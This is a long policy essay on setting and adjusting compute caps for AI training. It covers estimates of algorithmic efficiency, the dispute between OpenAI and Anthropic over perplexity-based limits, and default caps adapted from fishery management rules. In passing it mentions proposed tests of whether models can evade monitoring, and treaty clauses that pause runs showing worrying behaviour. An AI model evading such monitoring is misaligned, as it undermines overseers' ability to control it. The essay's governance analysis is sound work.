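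Training compute is the easier of the two to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, describes two methods. One starts from the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10^25 operations. The other starts from the model, and usually assumes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

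### Why a fixed cap loosens

If the multiplier for better algorithms triples every year, then after three years a cap of 10^25 FLOP will allow models that would have taken 27 times that much compute when the cap was set. A limit on fishing days also loosens as boats improve, but much more slowly.

To hold effective compute constant, a regulator has to divide the cap by the multiplier, and so needs an estimate of it.

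### How researchers estimate the multiplier

The most direct method is to measure how much compute newer algorithms need to match an old result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for image classification and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. According to the paper, this may greatly understate progress. The comparison can begin only once some model has reached the capability, so it leaves out the work that first made the capability possible.

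For language models, researchers often estimate the multiplier as a residual. They work out how much capability should have risen from extra compute alone, and credit the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the conventional model as

C = A × T,

where C is an index of capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. A is then simply C divided by T. Economists estimate productivity in the same way, from the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. The weakness is that every error in C or T ends up in A. If a developer used 2 × 10^25 FLOP but outsiders believe it used 10^26, their estimate of A will be five times too low.

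*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a more detailed model of this kind to results published between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes a similar approach using a capability index that combines many benchmarks. It compares leading models' scores on this index with their training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

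Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments instead. They trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year.

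The table applies these rates to a cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Multiplier after three years | Cap that keeps effective compute at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Small language models (Patel and Han) | 1.9 | 6.7 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Language models, halving every 14 months | 1.8 | 5.9 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Language models, halving every 8 months | 2.8 | 23 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
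| Language models, halving every 5 months | 5.3 | 147 | 6.8 × 10^22 |

After only three years, the highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of 29, partly because the studies measured different things. Patel and Han, for instance, suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, and that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't detect.

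None of these estimates covers 2026, and progress has apparently sped up since. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published on how well 13 of its models predict text. The prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger runs also reduce the error, so the multiplier is not necessarily growing seven times as fast. Still, the change is a good reason not to extend the older rates to the present.

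### Why no single multiplier fits every run

The calculations so far assume that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. The 2024 study of language models made this assumption because, when its researchers let the benefit vary with the size of the run, the variation seemed negligible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concluded that the variation is large enough to matter.

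The researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of 10, so most of the estimated gain remained unexplained.

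Researchers trained models of several sizes and found that most of the gain from better algorithms came from replacing LSTMs (an older design that processes text one token at a time) with transformers, the design behind current language models. The advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run. When the researchers extrapolated their results to the largest runs of 2023, the innovations together explained an efficiency gain of about 6,900 times, most of it from this change.

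Some invented numbers show how one algorithm can have many multipliers. Suppose two designs perform equally well at 10^15 FLOP, but above that the error falls in proportion to compute^−0.05 for the old design and compute^−0.06 for the new one. To match a run of the new design with compute T, the old design needs more compute by a factor of

multiplier = (T / 10^15)^(0.06/0.05 − 1) = (T / 10^15)^0.2.

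The multiplier is 10 at 10^20 FLOP and 100 at 10^25. A regulator who measured it at 10^20 to save money and applied it to runs of 10^25 would set the cap ten times too high. Using the large-run figure for a small developer would overstate that developer's effective compute tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by tens of thousands for frontier developers and by far less for small ones.

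*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that the conventional model is wrong for this reason and considers an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer has more compute. The real relation presumably lies between the two models. Developers may also have found algorithms that favour large runs because they were working on large runs, in which case the pattern could change if runs stopped growing.

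How much this matters in practice depends on how far apart in time the compared training runs are. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Runs don't grow much in that time, so their growth inflates the measured gain far less than in a comparison between 2012 and 2023. That seems right, but it depends on his guess about how often companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would test it.

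### Gains after pretraining

Most of these estimates concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model through post-training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers or completed tasks. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering.

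A developer can also use more compute on inference, which means running the finished model. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares training to improving a person's intuition, and inference to giving the person more time to think. Charts of the benefit often put compute on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Gaining capability through inference therefore takes a lot of compute, but a limit on training compute doesn't restrict it.

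Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. That total includes reinforcement learning, but it is harder to interpret because an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one used for pretraining.

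### Thresholds that trigger duties and caps that forbid

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act still allows developers to train such models, whereas a cap would make that illegal.

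The Act also provides for updating the threshold as technology develops. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They advise against trying to make the threshold track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms make that harder every year, and would instead use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Whether a limit should rise or fall can depend on its purpose. A cap meant to hold capability constant has to fall as algorithms improve, but a threshold meant to catch only the leading developers has to rise if they keep using larger runs.

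California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and has a state agency recommend each year whether to update its definitions. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them with much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone can therefore fail to cover capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

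Hard caps exist only as proposals. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An error in the multiplier matters more under a cap than under a threshold that triggers duties, because a cap that is too low prevents some developers from building their models, while a threshold that is too low makes them file unnecessary reports. If either is too high, it may not cover some dangerous models.

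McCandlish's disclosure is awkward for any agreement that relies on finding large computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the figures include post-training and worries that clusters too small for inspectors to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

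### The dispute over perplexity

One way to avoid the multiplier is to measure the result of pretraining instead of its inputs. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Evaluators run it on text it has not seen, take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each correct token, and average the results. This average is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 scores 0.92, and one that always gives it 0.5 scores 0.69. If a new algorithm makes pretraining more efficient, the score improves, so no one has to estimate how much compute needs have fallen.

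OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a shared yardstick on November 22, 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's own measurements and suggests "common limits" based on perplexity and other measures. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards before each step up.

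Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss, partly because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. His best evidence came from OpenAI's models. The figures below are from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), and the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

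| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about 16 months of progress at Epoch AI's long-run trend of 16.6 points a year, and the limit would have detected none of it. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 with almost the same loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

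According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic warned in its reply that a limit on loss would also give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the delay to find better training methods.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. He fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to their log-perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall. If that held for the leading companies too, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, though the interval for the share that would continue is 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts whether it would hold under a real cap, because developers would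 put more of their effort into post-training, so the slowdown could well be smaller.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, though this problem is easier to solve. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, the one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.90 per token and the one that splits it into 130 scores 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference, provided everyone uses the same test text.

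Cheating on a perplexity limit is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect subtler versions, and think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain models to bring out hidden abilities. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit were lifted or broken.

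Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour the proposal as a first standard that developers could amend. Pachocki himself had acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances made after pretraining and is hard to compare between labs, and had asked for limits based on other measurements too. Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies agree that perplexity alone isn't enough but differ on how central it should be.

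### Missing, disputed and undisclosed estimates

A regulator may lack a usable multiplier for three different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

Sometimes the estimate is missing because nobody has measured it. To measure the multiplier for a run of 10^26 FLOP directly, someone would have to train an old design until it matched the new model, which would be enormously expensive and produce a model nobody needs. Researchers extrapolate from small runs instead. More experiments at intermediate sizes would help, but the figure for the largest runs will probably remain an extrapolation.

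In other cases experts disagree about the estimates, such as whether the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 5 months or every 14. A regulator can then work with the range and decide how much risk to accept, as a fishery council does when it chooses P*, the acceptable probability of overfishing. But agreement between studies would not prove them right, because studies that assume the multiplier is the same for every run size share an error, just as stock assessments can share a mistaken estimate of natural mortality.

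The third possibility is that developers have the data but don't share it. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's. If so, anyone who calculated the multiplier as a residual from those estimates underestimated the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. Under a cap on effective compute, that mistake would have let the company train larger models, so an efficient developer would have a reason not to correct it. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals and that a lower threshold would cover more of its own models, so its disclosure went against this interest.

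Partial disclosure has limits too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute, among other measures, and acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside AI labs. Anthropic also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusually close access to study how far AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

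## What default caps on AI training would the fishery rules give?

A default cap is a limit on training compute that applies automatically when regulators have no agreed estimate of effective compute. Published work includes proposed caps of 10^24 FLOP, methods for metering compute, measures of capability, a study of how much compute researchers need to invent better algorithms, and the fishery formulas themselves. Nobody has published an application of those formulas to compute. The caps, tiers and adjustment rules calculated in this section are illustrations, mostly with invented inputs, and nobody has tested them, even in simulation.

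### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A metered training run corresponds to a reliable catch record. Erben and colleagues would have regulators rely mainly on the hardware-based count of training compute. It is within a factor of two of the count based on the model's size, even when outsiders have to guess some inputs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload with the chip-hours it used. They argue that thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat, an accuracy that few fisheries' catch records reach.

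Counts of training compute can be incomplete, just as catch records can omit unreported fish. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI points out that the usual counts miss the teacher's contribution, along with the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to run the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance. Developers under a new cap could distill from large models that already exist.

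The efficiency multiplier corresponds to the unknown size of the stock. Without knowing the multiplier, a regulator can't tell how much capability a given amount of compute has produced.

The comparison breaks down over time because compute has no sustainable yield. A fish stock produces a surplus, so boats can take some catch every year indefinitely. But the same 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model each year, even if nobody exceeds the cap. As an example of how far algorithms can substitute for hardware, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but there would still be a gap even if the true figure were considerably higher.

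Fishing less lets a stock recover, but developers keep the algorithms they have already found even if a regulator lowers the cap. Overfishing also usually takes years of excessive catches by a whole fleet, so someone may notice in time, whereas a single training run could produce a dangerous model. An AI cap therefore has to apply to each run and be right before the run starts.

### A fixed fraction of past compute

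The simplest default copies the 1998 fishery scalars: take the compute of past training runs and allow 75, 50 or 25 percent of it. Better algorithms then offset the cut after

years = ln(1 / fraction) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency).

| Cap as a share of past compute | Months until offset, gain of 1.9 a year | Gain of 3 a year | Gain of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 50 percent | 13 | 8 | 4 |
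| 25 percent | 26 | 15 | 7 |

The usual figure for the yearly gain is threefold. It comes from the 2024 study of language models, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses it to explain the cap in its draft treaty. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that more recent data suggest a much faster rate. The tenfold column is a guess at what "much faster" might mean.

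The slower rate is plausible for a different reason. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reworks the evidence that some algorithms help large runs far more than small ones. Between 2017 and 2025, while runs were growing, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient, doubling in efficiency every seven months. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, with efficiency doubling every 13 months, or growing 1.9-fold a year. A hard cap stops the largest runs from growing, so it may also slow the multiplier's growth. But the lowest cap anyone has seriously proposed for frontier training is 10^24 FLOP, a million times larger, and the rate at that scale could be quite different.

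In every column, the scalar matters less than time. Even the harshest cut buys about two years at the slowest rate, after which a level cap allows more capability than before the cut. A level default therefore needs a built-in decline or an expiry date. If past runs used 10^25 FLOP and the cap starts at half of that, dividing it by three each year gives:

| Year | Declining cap (FLOP) | Effective compute if the gain is 3 a year | Effective compute if the gain is 5 a year |
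|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |

If the true gain is fivefold a year, the schedule is too slow, and effective compute grows almost fivefold in three years. That is still far less than the 125-fold growth under a level cap. But a schedule built on old data could fall well behind after a change like the one Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's prediction errors in 2026. ICES cuts the catch it advises for the least-known fish stocks by 20 percent every three years. To offset a threefold yearly gain, a compute cap would have to fall by 96 percent in the same time.

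An expiry date is simpler, but its effect depends on what happens when it passes. If the cap lapses with no limit to replace it, developers who dislike it have a reason to stall until then. If permission for large runs lapses instead, they have a reason to help produce an estimate.

The published proposals use a single number that an agency can revise. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium on training above 10^24 FLOP, with an international agency updating the figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, proposed the same cap. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, that cap was about nine times as permissive by then. The treaty's cap is below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. A threefold buffer lasts one year at that rate,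 and MIRI expects such an agreement to take one to two years to come into effect. The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, and without that restriction the buffer could be gone before the cap applied to anyone.

Regulators would also have to decide whose past compute to use. Capping each developer at a fraction of its own past compute would penalise those who trained efficiently, while a cap based on the industry's largest run may not restrict them. If the largest run outside Anthropic was 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a cap at 25 percent of it would, by McCandlish's account, have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

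### Taking a one-time jump out of the trend

Depletion-corrected average catch (DCAC) removes the part of past catch that came from shrinking the stock. The same idea applies to past efficiency gains, some of which may have come from a single discovery.

Suppose algorithms became 10,000 times as efficient over eight years. That is an average gain of 10,000^(1/8), or about 3.2-fold a year. If a one-time jump accounted for 30-fold of the total, the remaining gain was 333-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. A cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls at the average rate reaches 3.2 × 10^23 after three years, while one that falls at the rate without the jump reaches 1.1 × 10^24.

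In a fishery, removing the windfall lowers the catch limit, so a cautious manager errs toward removing too much. The same correction makes the compute cap more than three times as loose, so the cautious choice there is to leave the jump in the trend and assume that another may come. Erben and colleagues note that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. A second 30-fold jump would multiply the effective compute allowed under any cap by 30 within months, and no one could have predicted the timing from either trend.

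Unlike a fishing windfall, which is gone once boats have caught it, a better algorithm stays available. So even if a regulator leaves the resulting jump out of the forecast, the current value of the multiplier must still include it.

The correction can make a large difference, as it does for the 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought attributes almost all of that gain to the switch to transformers, which made training about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Extending that pattern to 10^18 gives a gain of about 60 times from the switch. Dividing 155 by 60 leaves a factor of 2.6 over eight years, or 13 percent a year, and a cap based on that rate would hardly need to fall. Such a cap would be reckless, because better training data alone raised efficiency by about 50 percent a year in Patel and Han's small-model experiments.

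### A deduction for uncertainty

The P* formula from the Pacific fishery carries over almost unchanged. Suppose regulators want no run above 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Their median estimate of the multiplier is 9, which is two years of threefold gains, so the unadjusted cap is 10^26 / 9, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If errors in the multiplier are lognormal with standard deviation sigma, then

cap = (10^26 / 9) × exp(z × sigma),

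where z is the standard normal quantile of P*, now the accepted probability that a run at the cap exceeds the effective limit. The table uses a sigma of 1.44, the Pacific council's former value for stocks with little more than a catch record.

| P* | Cap (FLOP) | Chance that a run at the cap exceeds the limit more than tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.5 percent |
| 0.45 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 percent |
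| 0.10 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 0.2 percent |
| 0.01 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 0.004 percent |

The sigma of 1.44 is borrowed from fisheries and has no connection to algorithms. The 2024 study estimates that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, an interval that implies a sigma of only about 0.55 after two years. With that value, the cap at a P* of 0.10 is 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But the interval leaves out errors that the study shares with others, such as treating the multiplier as the same for runs of every size. The same interval also adds about 0.27 to sigma for every year since the last measurement, because uncertainty about the growth rate compounds, so a five-year-old estimate would have a sigma close to 1.44.

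A standard result from inventory planning helps in choosing P*. If a cap that is too high costs H for each unit of error, and one that is too low costs L, the expected cost is lowest when

P* = L / (L + H).

The Pacific council's ceiling of 0.45 therefore suits cases where overshooting is only 1.2 times as bad as undershooting. That ratio is defensible for a stock that can recover within a decade. A P* of 0.10 implies a ratio of 9, and a P* of 0.01 implies a ratio of 99. If exceeding the limit could cause irreversible harm, 0.45 is much too high, and 0.10 looks more like an upper bound than a cautious choice.

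Setting a new cap every year strengthens the case for a low P*. If regulators use a P* of 0.10 each year and the errors are independent, the chance of exceeding the limit at least once in ten years is 65 percent. The errors would probably persist from year to year, which brings the figure closer to 10 percent but also means that a cap set too high would tend to stay too high. A lower limit the next year can help an overfished stock, but it may not undo the harm from exceeding a limit on AI training.

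The formula doesn't determine how low the cap should be. At a P* of 0.01, the cap depends on the extreme tail of a distribution that nobody has measured. Taken to its extreme, the argument also leads to no training at all, just as a catch of zero always prevents overfishing.

It also treats the limit of 10^26 as known, although MIRI stresses that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. If the dangerous level is as uncertain as the multiplier, and the two errors are independent, sigma rises from 1.44 to 2.04. A P* of 0.10 then gives a cap of 8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is close to the treaty's 10^24 only by coincidence, because MIRI used judgment and not this formula.

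### Tiers that reward disclosure

A fishery council makes a larger deduction when its scientists know less. A compute regulator could do the same by using a higher sigma when the evidence is poorer. The next table uses the Pacific council's current baseline values and keeps the median multiplier at 9.

| Evidence about a developer's algorithms | Sigma | Cap at P* 0.45 | Cap at P* 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
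| Audited tests at several run sizes, repeated by outsiders | 0.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Outside estimates from small models | 1.0 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Metered compute only | 2.0 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 8.6 × 10^23 |

At a P* of 0.45, a developer with the best evidence may use only 21 percent more compute than one with the worst. At a P* of 0.10, it may use almost seven times as much. The fishery tiers give fishers little reason to support a survey because councils choose a P* close to 0.5, where sigma hardly affects the catch limit. A compute regulator that chose a low P* for safety would also give developers a strong incentive to disclose.

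Disclosure may reveal that a developer's algorithms are better than outsiders thought, which lowers its cap. If its true multiplier is 20 instead of 9, the cap in the top tier is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, still three times its cap without disclosure. A developer gets a higher cap by not disclosing only if its true multiplier is above about 60. In the Pacific example, by contrast, an assessment that lowered the overfishing limit by just over 12 percent was enough to cancel the reward.

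Developers with the most efficient algorithms are the most likely to be above that break-even point, and regulators need to hear from them most. A tier system can't solve this problem by itself. Regulators could also require disclosure, or they could lower the bottom cap, though a lower cap would also punish small developers that can't afford the tests.

### A cap that moves with a capability measure

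ICES adjusts last year's advice by the trend in a survey. For compute, the nearest equivalent to a survey is regular testing of models trained with a fixed amount of compute. The draft treaty would do something similar by monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says this should keep inspectors roughly informed of any algorithmic progress that happens despite the bans.

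Suppose the best model trained with 10^23 FLOP gains s points on a capability index between two reviews, and that using ten times as much compute is worth p points. The gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(s/p), so the cap becomes

new cap = previous cap × 10^(−s/p).

If s is 3 and p is 6, the cap falls to 32 percent of its previous value, from 3.1 × 10^24 to 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The cap stays the same if the score does not change.

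Small errors in the score can change the cap substantially. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 on its index, with a 90 percent interval of about 140.9 to 143.7. With p at 6, an error of 1.4 points changes the cap by a factor of 1.7. The value of p also depends on how Epoch AI combines the benchmarks, since that affects the spacing of the index.

The test models need the same post-training as commercial ones. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A signal measured before post-training could miss more than half of the progress. The tests should also cover several run sizes, because an algorithm that adds little at 10^23 FLOP may add much more near the cap.

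ICES limits cuts in its advice to 30 percent at a time, mainly so that noise in the survey does not disrupt the fishery. If a compute cap could also fall by no more than 30 percent a year, effective compute could still double annually when algorithms improve threefold each year. It would be safer to limit only the increases, letting the cap fall as far as the signal indicates but rise by no more than 20 percent at a review.

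A trend alone can't show whether the starting cap was safe, just as a flat survey can't show whether a stock is already depleted. ICES uses fish length as a separate check. For compute, that check could be Kaplan's proposed tests of whether models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. *Article IV*, the training clause of a similar draft treaty, would let the treaty's agency pause a run or a whole class of runs if monitoring indicated worrying capabilities or behaviour.

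### Gaming, withheld data and disputes

Unlike fish, developers would have a reason to skew the measurements. If a cap falls when test models improve, they would want the test models to do badly. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, describes his warning that a developer could alter its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues add that honest changes can look the same. For example, the perplexity of a company's models may worsen if it stops training them to predict the next token and uses another objective. The best protection is for evaluators to train the test models themselves. *Article IV* would make this possible by requiring developers to hand over all training code for runs in the monitored band and give inspectors supervised access to the data.

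Companies could also relabel work so that it did not count toward a cap. For limits on research compute, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They note that counting everything a company does would be the most robust definition, but would leave no exempt compute for safety research. For training runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that a model assembled from several trained models should count only the compute of the largest one. A model assembled from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25, not 10^26. They found no sign that developers were exploiting this, but they were writing about a threshold that triggers duties. A ban would tempt developers much more, so adding up the compute of all ten would be the safer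 default.

Regulators may learn of progress late even if nobody cheats. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's published curve included three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November one scored well above the company's best public model. An index of public models would not have shown that jump. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly where it stood, so regulators would probably get better data by asking for confidential reports than by requiring publication.

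If regulators recalculated a 75 percent cap every year from runs the cap had already limited, it would fall to 56 percent of the original compute, then 42 percent. This ratchet effect is a defect in a fishery. A compute cap does need to fall, but this decline would be too slow. With threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, effective compute would still grow 2.25 times a year. The rate of decline would also depend on an arbitrary scalar instead of evidence about algorithms. Regulators would do better to fix the reference years and set the decline openly. The reference years should end before regulators announce the rule, or developers will have a reason to train the largest models they can while those runs still count.

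A rule that follows the largest current runs can instead ratchet upward. Erben and colleagues consider setting the EU's threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, and warn that leading companies could then choose what to disclose to move it. The method also doesn't account for gains in efficiency. If a hard cap used the same formula, one very large run by an exempt or foreign developer would raise the limit for everybody.

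Someone must also decide when an estimate counts as missing. If the default is stricter than the estimated cap, developers will defend even a poor estimate, while supporters of a lower cap will claim that even a good one is disputed. The decision is easier if the default applies automatically from a fixed date unless a named scientific body has certified an estimate within, say, the past six months. Developers can then avoid the default only by helping to produce evidence, and supporters of a lower cap can't prolong it merely by objecting to an estimate.

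*Article IV*, by contrast, treats a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as approved if its agency does not respond to the developer's report within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review without limit and the developer's government can appeal against excessive delay. This prevents an unresponsive agency from blocking ordinary research. For a run near a hard cap, refusal would be the safer default, because an overworked agency is most likely to miss its deadline when many developers are starting large runs at once. OpenAI's proposal leaves the question open. Larsen and colleagues point out that it does not specify who would judge compliance, and they want a third party to do it.

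### Would a cap slow the algorithms themselves?

A declining cap would be easier to maintain if it also slowed the discovery of better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea on 36 past innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute of the experiments reported in each innovation's original paper, then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps.

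About half of them would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible with only eight H100s, Nvidia chips that leading developers use by the tens of thousands. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a 25,000th of the treaty's cap. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations because they only reorganised a calculation whose result was already known, though some of them needed many chips at once.

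Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The case against relying on a cap on single training runs is even stronger, because it would let a company carry out thousands of smaller experiments, whereas Barnett's caps cover all the operations in a project.

Some of the study's gaps point the other way. It counts only published experiments, not the failures before them or the later work of proving an idea at scale. It also leaves out post-training and everything closed laboratories keep secret. But researchers under a cap might use less compute, so the published amounts aren't necessarily what they needed. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours banning some research on algorithms, and his finding supports that policy. However, the catalogue is public and the method is simple enough for critics to repeat.

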